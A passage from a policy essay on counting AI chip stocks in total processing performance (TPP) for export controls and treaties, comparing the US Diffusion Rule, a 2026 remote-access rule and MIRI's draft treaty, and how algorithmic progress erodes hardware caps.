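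Peak ratings do not have this problem, because they are an upper bound. BIS's guide describes APP as a "not to exceed" value, and TPP is one too. Better software could have made DeepSeek's H800s at most 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits, or 4.6 times at 8 bits. A regulator can allow for that margin when setting the limit.

A limit would also change the incentives of the people who run the tests. Companies enter MLPerf to show how fast their systems are, so they have good reason to tune them well. Under a limit, an owner would prefer a slow result. The owner could use poor software, lower the clock speed or leave links unconnected, then restore everything after the inspectors left. The laboratory tests that the US requires for some chip exports have a similar weakness.

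Li and colleagues propose random checks to catch operators in their network who exaggerate the capacity they are paid for. Every few minutes, a chip receives a small calculation and must return the correct answer before a deadline. A chip slower than the operator claims would miss the deadline. The same checks would not catch an owner who wanted to stay under a cap, because the owner could easily make a fast chip respond slowly.

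A treaty would also need a factor for every chip in the stock, including old models and chips that a government designed for its own use. MLPerf has results only for systems that someone chose to submit, and in the November training round only NVIDIA's chips had results for every test. To work out a peak rating, inspectors need only a data sheet or, if there is none, the number of arithmetic circuits and the clock speed.

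A weighted score can be as easy to check as a peak rating if it uses only published specifications. But the weights have no obviously correct values, and changing them can multiply a chip's count by three or more. APP needed only two weights, and the countries that adopted it mostly wanted to control the same kinds of supercomputers. Rivals negotiating five weights for AI chips would know in advance which values favored their own stock. TPP also involves a choice of weight, because it multiplies speed by bit width, but most chips get the same rating at 16 and 8 bits.

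Peak ratings are therefore the best basis for the count, with benchmarks as an occasional check. If several independent tests showed that a new type of chip was, say, twice as useful as its TPP would indicate, the parties could agree on a higher factor for that type and keep it fixed, so that later software improvements would not change anyone's total. They would have to choose the tests before seeing the results, because otherwise each side could favor the tests on which its own chips did worst.

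## Caps written in aggregate units

TPP measures the performance of a single chip. A limit on a stock of chips also has to specify which chips to add together, whether by country, company, data center or cluster, and over what period. The US government has written such limits twice, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and in a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. A third example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

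| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s | Added up over | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: country allocation | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | Chips licensed to one country | 2025 to 2027 as a whole |
| Diffusion Rule: approved company | 633,000,000 to 5,064,000,000 | 40,000 to 320,000 | One company's chips in one country | Rises by quarter until 2027 |
| Diffusion Rule: small orders | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | One buyer's purchases | Calendar year |
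| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 758 | Computing power that a data center, or a linked group, provides to certain foreign companies | At any time |
| MIRI draft | 253,440 | 16 | One cluster | At any time |

The largest of these limits is about 20,000 times the smallest. BIS wanted the Diffusion Rule to keep the biggest clusters in most foreign countries about a year behind the leading ones. MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a powerful new model in secret, which takes far fewer chips.

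### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier US controls applied to even small numbers of chips going to China and a few dozen other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added limits on how many advanced chips most of the remaining countries could accumulate. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. The strict rules for China and other countries under a US arms embargo did not change. All other countries, including India and Luxembourg, got an allocation.

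The allocation was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, regardless of the country's size. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%, to a maximum equivalent to about 99,800 H100s.

Small orders did not need a license. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, counting purchases from all exporters. An exporter cannot see what its competitors have sold, so the buyer had to certify its own total.

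BIS described the small-order limit as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models, and said that the country allocation would let users develop any model short of the frontier. The first statement is better supported than the second. The same rule treated 10^26 training operations as the threshold for an advanced model. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order limit would take 4.7 years to perform that many operations, but the 49,900 in a country's allocation would take 59 days if they all went to one developer.

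#### Larger limits for approved companies

Companies that accepted strict security requirements could apply for much larger limits. For companies from outside the US and its 18 allies, the limit in each country started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS forecast the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and aimed to keep the limits about 12 months behind that forecast.

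These limits correspond to round numbers of H100s. Dividing 633,000,000 by 15,825 gives exactly 40,000, and dividing the later limits by the same figure gives 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000, 170,000, 220,000, 270,000 and 320,000. That divisor is close to the H100's TPP of 15,832, so BIS evidently planned in H100s and converted the results to TPP for the legal text. The country allocation rounds to 50,000 H100s and the small-order limit to 1,700.

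The approved companies' chips did not count toward the country allocation, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. Five of them at the 2027 limit would have had a combined 25 billion TPP, 32 times the country's allocation. The rule therefore limited what each approved company could build in a country and what everyone without approval could build there together, but it did not limit the country's total.

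Approved companies from the US and allied countries had percentage limits instead. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in one country, more than that country's total allocation.

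A percentage cap does not need regular updates, because the limit grows with the company. In its January 2026 rule on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security also uses a percentage, limiting shipments of each product to half of what US customers have received. But a percentage cap doesn't ensure that a stock of chips stays below a given size.

#### What the count left out

The allocations covered the installed base, so a chip no longer counted towards them after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This makes more sense for a burned-out chip than for a lost one, because a country from which smugglers had taken 1,000 chips would have been allowed to import 1,000 more.

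To track the total, BIS planned to add up the TPP on the licenses it granted, using the purchase orders that exporters had to attach. Small orders needed no license, so this sum would apparently have excluded them. Thirty buyers who each used the full small-order exemption for one year would have imported 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country allocation.

The rule was also unclear about the period the cap covered. It describes the 790 million as a single total for all three years, but elsewhere it says that BIS would measure progress by the licenses granted "in a given calendar year". If the count had restarted each January, a country could have received three times as much, but BIS almost certainly intended a single total.

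The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and called it poorly calibrated and "uninformed by accurate data". US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, around the date exporters were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. Nobody has therefore tested whether BIS could have kept an accurate count for more than a hundred countries.

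### The 12 million limit on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in another country. US export law long allowed this. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

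The November 2026 rule narrows that position. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million in aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as based where its parent company is, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, 222 B300s or 85 Rubins. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 chips rated at 40,000 TPP each, or 2.88 million in total, so the limit allows at most four racks. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese companies and the rest to companies from elsewhere without a license under this provision.

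The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case, so the 12 million is a threshold for review rather than a maximum.

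#### Which chips and uses count

The rule covers the chips in paragraphs a and b of ECCN 3A090 and the computers that contain them. High-bandwidth memory sold separately, which is in paragraph c, does not count. A manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign server, because there is no exemption for products with only a small share of US parts. The Diffusion Rule's allocations covered only the faster chips, in paragraph a.

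Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. TPP alone therefore no longer determines whether a data center needs a license. A data center that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese social media company doesn't need a license if the company uses them to recommend videos, but presumably does if the company also trains a language model on them at night. The data center's operator would therefore have to know what the customer is running.

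#### Linked data centers

The November rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing 3,000 H100s among four linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool resources, divide the work and hold copies of the same data as if they were one facility. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites might count as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

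This definition depends on how the operator runs the sites, not on the speed of the cables between them. Many large cloud companies could meet it, since they routinely move work between data centers and keep copies of data in several places. But a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500, without any operator exceeding the limit. It might train one model on all of them by exchanging updates only occasionally, although the operators had not linked their sites.

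#### Objections to the number

Most of the early reaction concerned the rule as a whole. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Morrison Foerster comes closest to objecting to the limit itself, naming the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

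The limit can be criticized as too low or too high. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a license. A data center at the limit, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which makes it impractical for training a leading model from scratch.

But training a good model can take much less computation. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations, which the same data center could perform in five months, or in half that time at 8-bit precision. DeepSeek's own cluster of 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of 32 million, so the limit would have slowed the company down by a factor of nearly three without stopping it. BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and 758 H100s can do a lot of that. At the speed reported for DeepSeek-R1,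 they could generate about 1.6 million tokens per second.

TPP suits cloud computing badly because it is a rate, and cloud customers pay for time. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for one week exceeds the limit, while one who rents 750 for a year stays within it and gets almost 20 times as much computing. A limit in H100-hours per year would treat these customers more sensibly, but BIS would then need usage records as well as a list of chips.

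The limit could also apply either to each customer separately or to all Chinese customers together. The Wiley alert describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data center could serve twenty Chinese companies with 700 H100s each if every company has its own limit, but only one of them if they share a limit.

### Sixteen H100s: the MIRI draft

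MIRI's draft treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-R1's training exceeded the higher one, as did that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24 operations.

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any "covered chip cluster" in a monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its chips add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft counts each H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,840, so the limit is 253,440. (The number 15,840 appears twice in the definition, since it is also the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s.)

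The drafters chose 16 because of how long training would take on that many chips. At 8 bits and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a hidden cluster just below the limit could easily do a training run that should have been monitored, but would need about two years to do a prohibited one.

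This calculation is less reassuring for newer chips. Seven B200s have a TPP of 252,000, just below the limit. If their owner could train at 4 bits, the chips would reach 10^24 operations in one year instead of two.

The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would own that many by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The drafters expect that intelligence services would easily find data centers with 100,000 H100s and would probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

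#### Is 16 the right number?

The drafters expected some critics to call the limit of 16 too high and others to call it too low. Those who find it too high could point out that the book the draft accompanies gives 8 as a clearly safe limit. The drafters reply that 16 is probably still safe for some time, and that the treaty's technical agency could lower the limit to 8 if necessary.

The other objection is that nobody could find every cluster of 17 chips. The drafters concede that enforcement would be hard, but suggest that governments could use sales records, interviews with data center technicians and ordinary police work, and that the treaty could start with the largest sites. One possible schedule would require owners to declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within another 30 days.

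Their answer seems reasonable for chips sold after the treaty takes effect, because only a few companies make them. It is weaker for the existing stock. If owners failed to declare 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in March 2026, those 200,000 would be enough for 12,500 clusters at the limit. No single cluster could do much, but the owners might connect them later.

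#### Adding memory

The web version of the draft counts only computing power. The paper's version also covers clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The table below shows the largest cluster of each type of chip that an owner could keep outside monitored facilities under each test.

| Chip | Computing power only | Memory only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 107 | 13 | 13 |
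| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| AMD MI325X | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1 | 4 | 1 |

*Assumes that only the memory in the chips' own packages counts.*

The memory test matters most for the H20. Under the first version, an owner could keep 107 H20s without monitoring. Together they would have as much memory bandwidth as 128 H100s, enough to run a large number of AI agents. The second version lowers the limit to 13 H20s. The memory test makes no difference for NVIDIA's newest chips, whose computing power has grown at least as fast as their memory.

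A cluster just below the memory limit could still hold DeepSeek-R1, which takes 671 GB at 8 bits. The test therefore limits how many copies of a large model someone can run in secret, but does not prevent them from running one. The text would also have to exclude ordinary server memory, because a single AI server often has more than 1,280 GB of it.

### Which small chips to leave out

All three texts need a way to exclude phones and laptops. The two US rules use ECCN 3A090 for this, so they share its gaps. A country that had reached its Diffusion Rule allocation could have kept importing H20s, which don't count because their TPP and performance density are too low. About 334,000 of them would have doubled the country's total TPP.

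The MIRI draft has no minimum rating. It counts chips "designed primarily for AI computations", plus other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI, and leaves the details to an annex. This avoids the H20 problem, but the definition might include gaming chips. If it does, an internet café with 64 good gaming chips could be a covered chip cluster, because each chip can have a TPP of 4,000 and 64 of them would exceed the limit.

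A minimum rating per chip would exempt the café, but smugglers and secret laboratories could then use the same exempt chips. As a compromise, the draft requires governments only to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. That threshold was sensible in 2025, when it separated data-center chips from nearly all others, but some gaming chips will eventually exceed it as they improve.

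### When separate sites count as one

The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to perform work together.

The second condition is strict. Each H100 in a typical large cluster has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, 16 times the limit. The draft defines bandwidth as a sum over the connections between servers, so 26 servers with ordinary office connections of 1 gigabit per second might also exceed the limit, depending on how inspectors add up the connections.

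An inspector can check a numerical test from the equipment. The November 2026 rule has no such number and requires someone to judge whether several data centers operate as a whole. But an owner could stay below the numerical limit of 25 gigabits per second and still train one model across several buildings, since experiments have shown that joint training can work over slow links when distant sites rarely exchange data. The third condition covers this case, but to apply it inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, which they cannot know about an undeclared cluster.

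The Diffusion Rule's country allocation avoided the problem by adding up all licensed chips in a country, whether or not they were linked. This method is the simplest and the hardest to get around by moving chips. It is also the bluntest, because 50,000 chips spread across 1,000 hospitals count the same as 50,000 in one training cluster.

### Who may change the number or the unit

The right limit also changes over time, and whether it rises or falls depends on its purpose. BIS wanted foreign clusters to stay about a year behind the leading ones, so the limits for approved companies rose eightfold in three years. MIRI wants to keep AI below a fixed level of capability, so its limits would have to fall as better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. The November 2026 rule has no schedule for raising or lowering the 12 million.

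BIS planned to review the Diffusion Rule's allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The November 2026 rule also amends BIS's regulations, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Companies that want a different threshold may therefore have to persuade officials outside the agency collecting their comments.

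Every US limit in aggregate TPP relies on the definition of TPP in BIS's technical notes to ECCN 3A090, so changing that definition can matter as much as changing the limit's number. If BIS rated chips only by their 8-bit floating-point speed, a B300's TPP would fall from 54,000 to 36,000. A data center could then provide Chinese companies with 333 B300s instead of 222 under the same limit of 12 million TPP.

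A treaty that referred to the US definition would give one party this power over everyone else. The MIRI draft instead includes the TPP formula in its own definitions. Scher and colleagues would also require only a few countries to consent to changes, with an Executive Council that starts with just the United States and China. That would make it easier to respond to a new type of chip, but each country would know how any proposed change affected its own stock.

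## What one cap permits under different units

Suppose a treaty limited every owner of AI chips to 12 million in aggregate TPP. This is the same figure as the US threshold for remote access, but the treaty cap would count every chip, including the H20s that the US rule doesn't count. The table below shows what an owner would get by filling the cap with one type of chip.

| Chip | Number | 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory (TB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip power (kW) |
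|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 757 | 749 | 1,498 | 61 | 2,536 | 530 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 5,067 | 750 | 1,500 | 486 | 20,268 | 2,027 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 222 | 500 | 999 | 60 | 1,709 | 244 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 997 | 750 | 1,499 | 128 | 3,190 | about 750 |

*One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. The 910C row assumes 0.76 H100e per chip, half that speed at 16 bits, and the commonly quoted 128 GB and 3,200 GB/s of memory. Its power is half of what a data center draws per chip.*

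The H100s, H20s and 910Cs have practically the same total speed as each other at 16 bits and at 8 bits, so the cap works as intended for arithmetic in these formats. The B300s are a third slower in these formats. Their TPP is high because of their 4-bit speed of 2,997 PFLOP/s, which is twice the 8-bit speed of any other stock in the table.

Memory varies far more, since an owner who chose H20s would have eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of one who chose H100s. The H20s would cost about $62 million at the average price of the large Chinese orders of early 2025, compared with $19 million to $23 million for the H100s, and would draw almost four times as much power. They would still be the better buy for an owner who mainly wanted bandwidth, because each terabyte per second would cost less than half as much.

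### The same cap in other units

Twelve million TPP is 758 H100s to the nearest whole chip. The treaty could therefore allow 758 chips of any kind, or 758 H100-equivalents measured by 8-bit speed. Or it could keep the TPP limit and add a memory bandwidth limit of 2,540 TB/s, about the combined bandwidth of 758 H100s. The next table shows how many chips of one type an owner could hold under each version.

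| Chip | 12 million TPP | 758 chips | 758 H100e (8-bit) | 12 million TPP and 2,540 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 757 | 758 | 758 | 757 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 5,067 | 758 | 5,067 | 635 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 222 | 758 | 333 | 222 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 997 | 758 | 997 | 793 |

Owners would choose different chips depending on what they wanted. The following table gives the largest total they could reach using only one of the four types, as a multiple of the total for 758 H100s.

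| Limit | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 1.0 | 2.0 (B300) | 8.0 (H20) | 8.0 (H20) |
| 758 chips | 2.3 (B300) | 6.8 (B300) | 3.4 (B300) | 2.3 (B300) |
| 758 H100e (8-bit) | 1.0 | 3.0 (B300) | 8.0 (H20) | 8.0 (H20) |
| 12 million TPP and 2,540 TB/s | 1.0 | 2.0 (B300) | 1.7 (910C) | 1.0 |

*The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the 4-bit column compares the B300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.*

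Under a limit on the number of chips, a Huawei 910C would count as much as an Nvidia Rubin. Everyone would therefore want the newest chips, and Huawei's customers would be at a disadvantage.

Switching from TPP to 8-bit H100e changes only the B300's row and would most benefit someone who trained models at 4 bits.

The bandwidth limit cuts the number of H20s allowed from 5,067 to 635, which would use only an eighth of the TPP allowance. Owners could still mix chips, though. Someone with 222 B300s could replace 10 of them with 226 H20s without exceeding either limit. The stock would lose less than 5% of its 4-bit speed and gain 48% in memory bandwidth.

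### Useful performance per counted unit

An owner at the limit will prefer the chip that does the most useful work for each unit it uses up. For any chip, relative to the H100, this is:

advantage = (useful performance ÷ the H100's) ÷ (counted units ÷ the H100's)

An H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 0.15 times its TPP. For work that depends only on bandwidth, a TPP cap therefore allows about 8 times (1.19 / 0.15) as much performance from H20s as from H100s. If the cap counts the same quantity that determines useful performance, every chip gives the same total under the cap and switching gains nothing. A cap therefore limits other kinds of performance less tightly than the one it counts.

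The chip with the highest useful performance per counted unit also sets the maximum for a mixed stock. Each chip contributes its counted units times its own ratio, so the total cannot exceed the cap times the highest ratio on the market. Mixing chips helps only if a second limit applies or the owner wants two kinds of performance.

The same logic applies to limits that don't involve chips. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pacing AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that the measure leaves out.

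#### Three kinds of work

The table below applies the ratio to the main uses of AI chips, under the 12 million TPP cap.

| Chip | Pre-training at 8 bits | Pre-training in the shortest format | Reinforcement learning | Serving many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

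*The last column uses the roofline model for a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits in servers of eight chips, with 1 GB of memory per conversation. The reinforcement learning column also assumes 8-bit work.*

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, depends mostly on arithmetic, so TPP is a good measure for it, apart from the choice of number format. The B300 is the worst of the four chips for a developer who trains at 8 bits and the best for one who can train at 4 bits.

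In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems. A grader scores the attempts, and training steps then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The table assumes that H100s would spend 70% of their time generating attempts and 30% on the training steps. A stock of H20s would generate attempts 4.7 times as fast and run the training steps at the same speed, so the same work would take 0.7 / 4.7 + 0.3 = 0.45 times as long, making the H20s 2.2 times as productive. If generating attempts took up 90% of the H100s' time, the H20s would be 3.4 times as productive.

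The H20s' advantage in serving users is a factor of 4.7 rather than 8, because arithmetic becomes their bottleneck when they handle many conversations at once. A TPP cap therefore also limits how much text a stock of chips can produce, whatever its memory. Each token takes about 140 billion operations for this model, so 1,500 PFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic can produce at most 10.7 million tokens per second. The H20s reach that limit, at least on paper, while the H100s produce about 2.3 million. A regulator who set the cap with H100s in mind would have underestimated the possible output by a factor of almost five.

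Adding the bandwidth limit would reverse the order. The 635 H20s could serve 60% as many tokens as the H100s and would pre-train models at an eighth of the speed.

In practice, owners would not always choose the chip with the largest advantage. Those short of money or electricity would care more about performance per dollar or per watt. Someone who already had 757 H100s would have to sell or scrap them before buying anything else. But the cap would give manufacturers a reason to design chips around it, as NVIDIA designed the H20 around US export controls.

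### How the limit changes over time

Even if nobody amended the treaty, 12 million TPP would not keep allowing the same amount of useful work.

#### New number formats

The next table fills the cap with successive generations of NVIDIA chips.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 757 | 333 | 222 | 85 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 749 | 749 | 500 | 340 |
| 8-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 1,498 | 1,499 | 999 | 1,488 |
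| 4-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | none | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,975 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2,536 | 2,564 | 1,709 | 1,632 |

The B300 is faster than the B200 only at 4 bits, so an owner who replaced 333 B200s with 222 B300s would keep their 4-bit speed but lose a third of their speed at other precisions. The cap allows less than half as much 16-bit speed with Rubins as with H100s.

How much this matters depends on which formats developers use, and they rarely say. On the forum LessWrong in December 2026, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained some of its Claude Opus models at 16 bits. He had previously assumed 8. If his guess is right, a TPP cap would get tighter for such a developer with each new chip generation, unless the developer changed formats.

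TPP also misses some improvements. Language models relate each token to earlier ones in a step called attention, which requires many exponentials as well as multiplications. NVIDIA doubled the B300's speed for exponentials, from 5 trillion to 10.7 trillion per second, and says that attention runs up to twice as fast as a result. This speedup doesn't count towards TPP, because an exponential is not a multiply-accumulate.

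#### Software and the reference chip

Better software can get more work out of the same chips, up to their peak speed. An owner who raised H100s from 40% to 60% of that peak would gain as much as from buying 50% more chips.

An H100-equivalent stays the same size if the treaty defines it as a fixed number of operations per second, but it would grow if the treaty defined it as the most common AI chip of the day. According to Pilz and colleagues, NVIDIA's V100 provided more than 90% of the installed performance in their data between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100's share passed 50% by July 2024. After about five years, a cap of 758 "common chips" would have allowed almost eight times as much 16-bit performance.

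A fixed reference has a milder problem. Working H100s will eventually be hard to find, and inspectors will then be comparing new chips with figures from an old data sheet. Those figures are good enough for a legal count but poor for judging what a stock of chips can do.

#### Better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score C to the number of training operations F:

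C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more training computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

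The annual factor is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, and had enough data to estimate k for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. They estimate an annual factor of 5 from LLaMA, 4 from LLaMA 2 and 20 from LLaMA 3.1, but trust the last estimate less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older figure of about 3, so 3 to 6 seems a reasonable working assumption.

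If the purpose of the cap were to keep models below a fixed level of capability, it would have to shrink by the same factor every year:

| Annual gain from algorithms | Cap after 1 year | In H100s | Cap after 2 years | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000,000 | 758 | 12,000,000 | 758 |
| 3-fold | 4,000,000 | 253 | 1,333,000 | 84 |
| 6-fold | 2,000,000 | 126 | 333,000 | 21 |
| 50-fold | 240,000 | 15 | 4,800 | 0.3 |

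At the central estimate, the cap would fall to 21 H100s in two years. That is close to the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft treaty, which its drafters already expect to be hard to enforce. A hardware cap can therefore compensate for better algorithms for only a few years, unless something else slows algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and their draft restricts both chips and research on training methods.

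#### What small training runs imply

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

A stock of 12 million TPP running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed could perform 10^25 operations in 193 days. To finish 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 16,200 H100s, or 257 million TPP. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's March 2026 estimate of the world's AI computing power. A country could be far behind others in total computing power and still have enough chips for one such run.

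*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A commenter added that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods made training three times as efficient, an imitator would still need 10^26. Nesov's point holds for a cap of 12 million TPP today, but would not hold for long with a sixfold efficiency gain each year.

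Despite the disclosure, a cap on a stock of chips could still be useful, because it also limits the experiments that developers run to find better methods, which the figure of 10^26 leaves out. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a cap cut research computing to a tenth and labor stayed the same, progress would run at 35% of its former speed, and a sixfold annual gain would become about 1.9-fold. The slowdown would be larger where AI agents do much of the research, because the agents run on the same chips.

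That calculation assumes the cap applies to everyone. If it applied only to some countries, their developers could copy methods that others had found with more chips.

The sixfold estimate may also be too high once computing power stops growing, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, the design that DeepSeek-V3 uses, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a paper which argues that much of the apparently steady progress came from such methods becoming more effective as training runs grew.

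Davidson thinks the effect on the companies' own measurements is probably small, because they seem to measure progress every few months, and their scale changes little in that time. But a developer under a low cap would work at a much smaller scale, where the companies' methods could help less. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this and assumed that the gain is the same at every scale.

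The central estimates roughly suggest that freezing computing power would have slowed progress by almost half. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year, and they would have improved by about 0.3 from better algorithms alone. In two years, a capped developer would still have made a gain equal to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Remedies

Four remedies could offset some of this drift and substitution. They would work best together, but each would favor some chipmakers and owners over others.

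#### A fixed reference with scheduled reviews

The treaty could fix the TPP formula and the size of an H100-equivalent, and have the parties review the limit every year. The unit of measurement would then be predictable, and the parties could argue about the limit instead of the whole method.

Reviews can change a threshold substantially. When Anthropic backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, it called 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

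Chip owners would lose from frequent cuts. After a sixfold reduction, someone with 757 H100s would have to switch off 631 of them. Developers with the best algorithms would gain from late reviews, so they would have reason to delay them. The treaty should therefore say what happens if the parties can't agree. If the old cap stays in force, a single country can keep it loose by refusing to negotiate. If the cap falls automatically, those who want a higher one would have to negotiate for it.

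Linking the cap to the frontier would avoid the negotiations, but it would raise the limit over time, while the treaty is meant to hold capabilities down. Pilz and colleagues include a supercomputer in their data only if it has at least 1% of the leading one's performance. A cap set by the same rule would have grown 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

#### A published table of ratings

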